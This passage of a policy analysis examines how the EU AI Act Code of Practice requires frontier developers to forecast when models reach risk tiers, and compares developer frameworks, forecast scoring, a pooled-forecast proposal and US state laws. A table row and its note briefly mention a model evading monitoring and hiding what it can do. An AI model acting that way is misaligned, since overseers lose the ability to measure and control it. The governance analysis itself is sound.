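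Article 78 of the AI Act requires the Commission and others who apply the Act to protect confidential information, including trade secrets. The public gets only a summary of the framework, and only where publication is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks. Developers can remove sensitive commercial information from the summary, which could easily include an estimate of when a company will have a much stronger model.

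OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the company's public summary, describes three tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, but does not estimate when OpenAI will reach the next tier. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) mentions risk tiers without defining them and gives no estimate either. These omissions do not show that either company broke the Code, because the estimates may be in the unredacted versions.

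Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses "alert thresholds", which are meant to warn that a model may reach a critical level before its next full assessment. To set one, Google has to implicitly forecast how much a model could improve before that assessment. Google says it may test more often or move the thresholds if progress makes its safety buffer too small. That is sensible, but outsiders can't score a threshold that has no date or probability.

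*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored developers' published safety frameworks against the standards of other high-risk industries and found a median score of 18 percent. A developer that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 percent.

### Which tiers can be resolved

Even a precise probability that a model will reach a tier is useless if nobody can tell whether the model has reached it. The table compares two tiers from METR's template with two from OpenAI's framework.

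| Tier | What the model can do | How someone could resolve it |
|---|---|---|
| METR, cyberattacks | Solve, half the time, hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours | Run a named set of challenges with a fixed setup |
| METR, AI research | Complete, half the time, machine learning projects that take experts at least eight hours, or make researchers more than twice as fast | Test the first part; the second depends on an estimate of the speed-up |
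| OpenAI, weapons, Tier 2 | Give novices meaningful help, compared with the tools of 2021, in creating known biological or chemical threats | Run a trial with novices on harmless tasks, or rely on experts' judgment |
| OpenAI, loss of control, Tier 3 | Outperform the best human experts on most complex projects and evade monitoring | No fixed list of projects, and the model may hide what it can do |

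METR's eight-hour tiers have a measurable definition, so forecasts of when a model will reach them can be checked. When METR published the template in August 2025, GPT-5's time horizon was a little over two hours. From there, a horizon that doubled every four months would reach eight hours in about seven months, and one that doubled every seven months would take almost 13. Six months after publication, Anthropic had a model that reached eight hours, but OpenAI's public models were still below that. A developer therefore can't simply use the industry trend as its own estimate. METR's horizon tasks are also only a rough substitute for the machine learning projects in the tier.

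OpenAI makes the final decision on its tiers by "holistic judgment". It has also treated models as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence. This is good safety practice, but it makes a forecast of when a model will reach a tier ambiguous. Suppose Northfield expects a model to reach a tier in two years, but after ten months its tests are too easy to rule the tier out, so it applies the tier as a precaution. The forecast was badly wrong if it was about the official classification, but may still be right if it was about actual capability. The framework has to specify which of these the developer is forecasting.

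Some risks may have no next tier to forecast. The top cyber tier in OpenAI's public framework closely matches "Critical", the level the company assigned to GPT-6 Astra. If Astra has reached that tier, OpenAI needs to add a higher one to comply with the Code. OpenAI calls its approach to harmful manipulation "exploratory" and publishes no tiers for it, although manipulation is one of the four risks that require them. The duty to forecast covers only risks with tiers, so a developer that defines no tiers for a risk also avoids having to forecast it.

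### Forecasting late or vaguely

The Code does not require anyone to score the estimates, so a developer faces no penalty for a vague one. Scoring would penalize vagueness. Northfield's 10th and 90th percentiles form an 80 percent interval from 5 to 40 months. If Northfield has the model after 10 months, its interval score is 35, where lower is better. A competitor that gave an interval from 3 months to 8 years would score 93.

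A developer can also make its final estimate more accurate by waiting to revise it. Suppose Northfield estimates in January that the next tier is two years away. In May, its unreleased model does unexpectedly well in early tests, so Northfield changes the estimate to one month. The model reaches the tier in June. The last estimate was accurate, but it gave the AI Office only a month's warning. Whoever scores the estimates should therefore weight each version by how long it stood, as Metaculus does with its users' forecasts.

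The Code also gives developers a reason to choose distant dates. Under Measure 4.2, a developer must act before it continues if it can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon become unacceptable. Northfield could have to start expensive security work now if it estimated three months, but not if it estimated three years. However, it also has a reason to be accurate, because a badly wrong estimate would stay in the AI Office's files, and officials could ask why Northfield had been so unprepared.

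Signatories and the AI Office have agreed to treat information about future plans as "subject to change", so a wrong estimate is probably not a violation in itself. That seems right, because punishing honest mistakes would push developers towards even vaguer forecasts. The Code does require developers to include a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable, and they may consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". The AI Office could therefore still expect a wider margin from a developer whose models had repeatedly reached tiers earlier than it forecast. It could also ask each developer to include a table of its past estimates and their outcomes in the yearly review of its framework.

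### The proposal to pool forecasts

At a meeting of signatories on 27 March 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute presented a way to collect forecasts from all the developers. Each would answer the same questions twice a year, and the public would see only an anonymous aggregate. The objections were about how often developers would have to answer and what the exercise would mean for compliance.

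Each developer defines its own tiers, so averaging one company's date for "Tier 3" with another's would produce a meaningless number. Asking every developer the same questions would solve this. The proposal also fits the Code, which allows developers to use aggregate forecasts made with other companies in their own estimates. But developers would need to answer independently first, because if they all adjusted their estimates towards the last published average, the next average would partly repeat the old one.

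The objection about frequency is weak because signatories already have to update the reports on their most capable models every six months. A yearly survey would also go out of date quickly. If time horizons double every four months, they grow almost threefold in six months and eightfold in a year.

More seriously, a developer may fear that officials will compare its answers with the estimates in its framework and treat any difference as evidence of non-compliance. The AI Office could promise not to use the answers for enforcement, or an independent organisation could collect them and pass on only the aggregate. Either would make candid answers more likely, though the AI Office would lose a useful check on the confidential estimates.

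The same average can also correspond to very different chances that at least one developer will cross a threshold. Suppose five developers each give a 20 percent chance of having a model above some threshold within a year. If their chances are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one will. If one developer gives 96 percent and the other four give 1 percent each, the average is still 20 percent, but the chance that at least one will is 96 percent. The average could badly mislead a government preparing for the first dangerous model. The survey could reduce this problem by also asking each developer for the chance that at least one company will cross the threshold.

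Readers of an anonymous aggregate can't tell which developers forecast well. The organisation that collects the answers could keep a private record of who gave each answer, send each company its own score and publish the distribution of scores. That would give developers some feedback without revealing anyone's plans.

The AI Office doesn't appear to have announced a decision on the proposal. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026), a summary of a meeting on 17 July, doesn't mention forecasting. At the meeting, the AI Office explained how studying the use of released models can help developers assess risks. The Code also requires developers to make their best efforts to gather information for their timeline estimates through such monitoring.

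### Three American state laws

California, New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier models, but none of these laws appears to require developers to forecast when they will reach a dangerous capability.

| Law | Main requirements | Forecast required? |
|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Safety frameworks, model reports, incident reports and timeline estimates, for signatories | Yes |
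| California, SB 53 | Published frameworks, incident reports within 15 days and whistleblower protections | Apparently not |
| New York, RAISE Act | Published frameworks and incident reports within 72 hours, from January 2027 | Apparently not |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Annual independent audits, from 2028 | Apparently not |

California's SB 53 requires developers to publish how they assess and manage catastrophic risks, according to Anthropic, which supported the bill. California also requires large developers to send it summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally. These summaries give officials some information about unreleased models, but only about ones that already exist.

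New York's rules apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, according to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026). *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026), says that Illinois was the first state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. If a developer promised in its framework to make forecasts and publish how they turned out, an auditor could probably check whether it did.

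Developers can write one framework for both Europe and California, as OpenAI did. METR revised its template in November 2025 to cover SB 53 as well as the Code, and kept the section on timeline estimates. But a developer has to publish its California framework, while it can give the estimates to Europe's AI Office in confidence. Unless a state requires forecasts and offers similar confidentiality, developers have little reason to include them in the American version.
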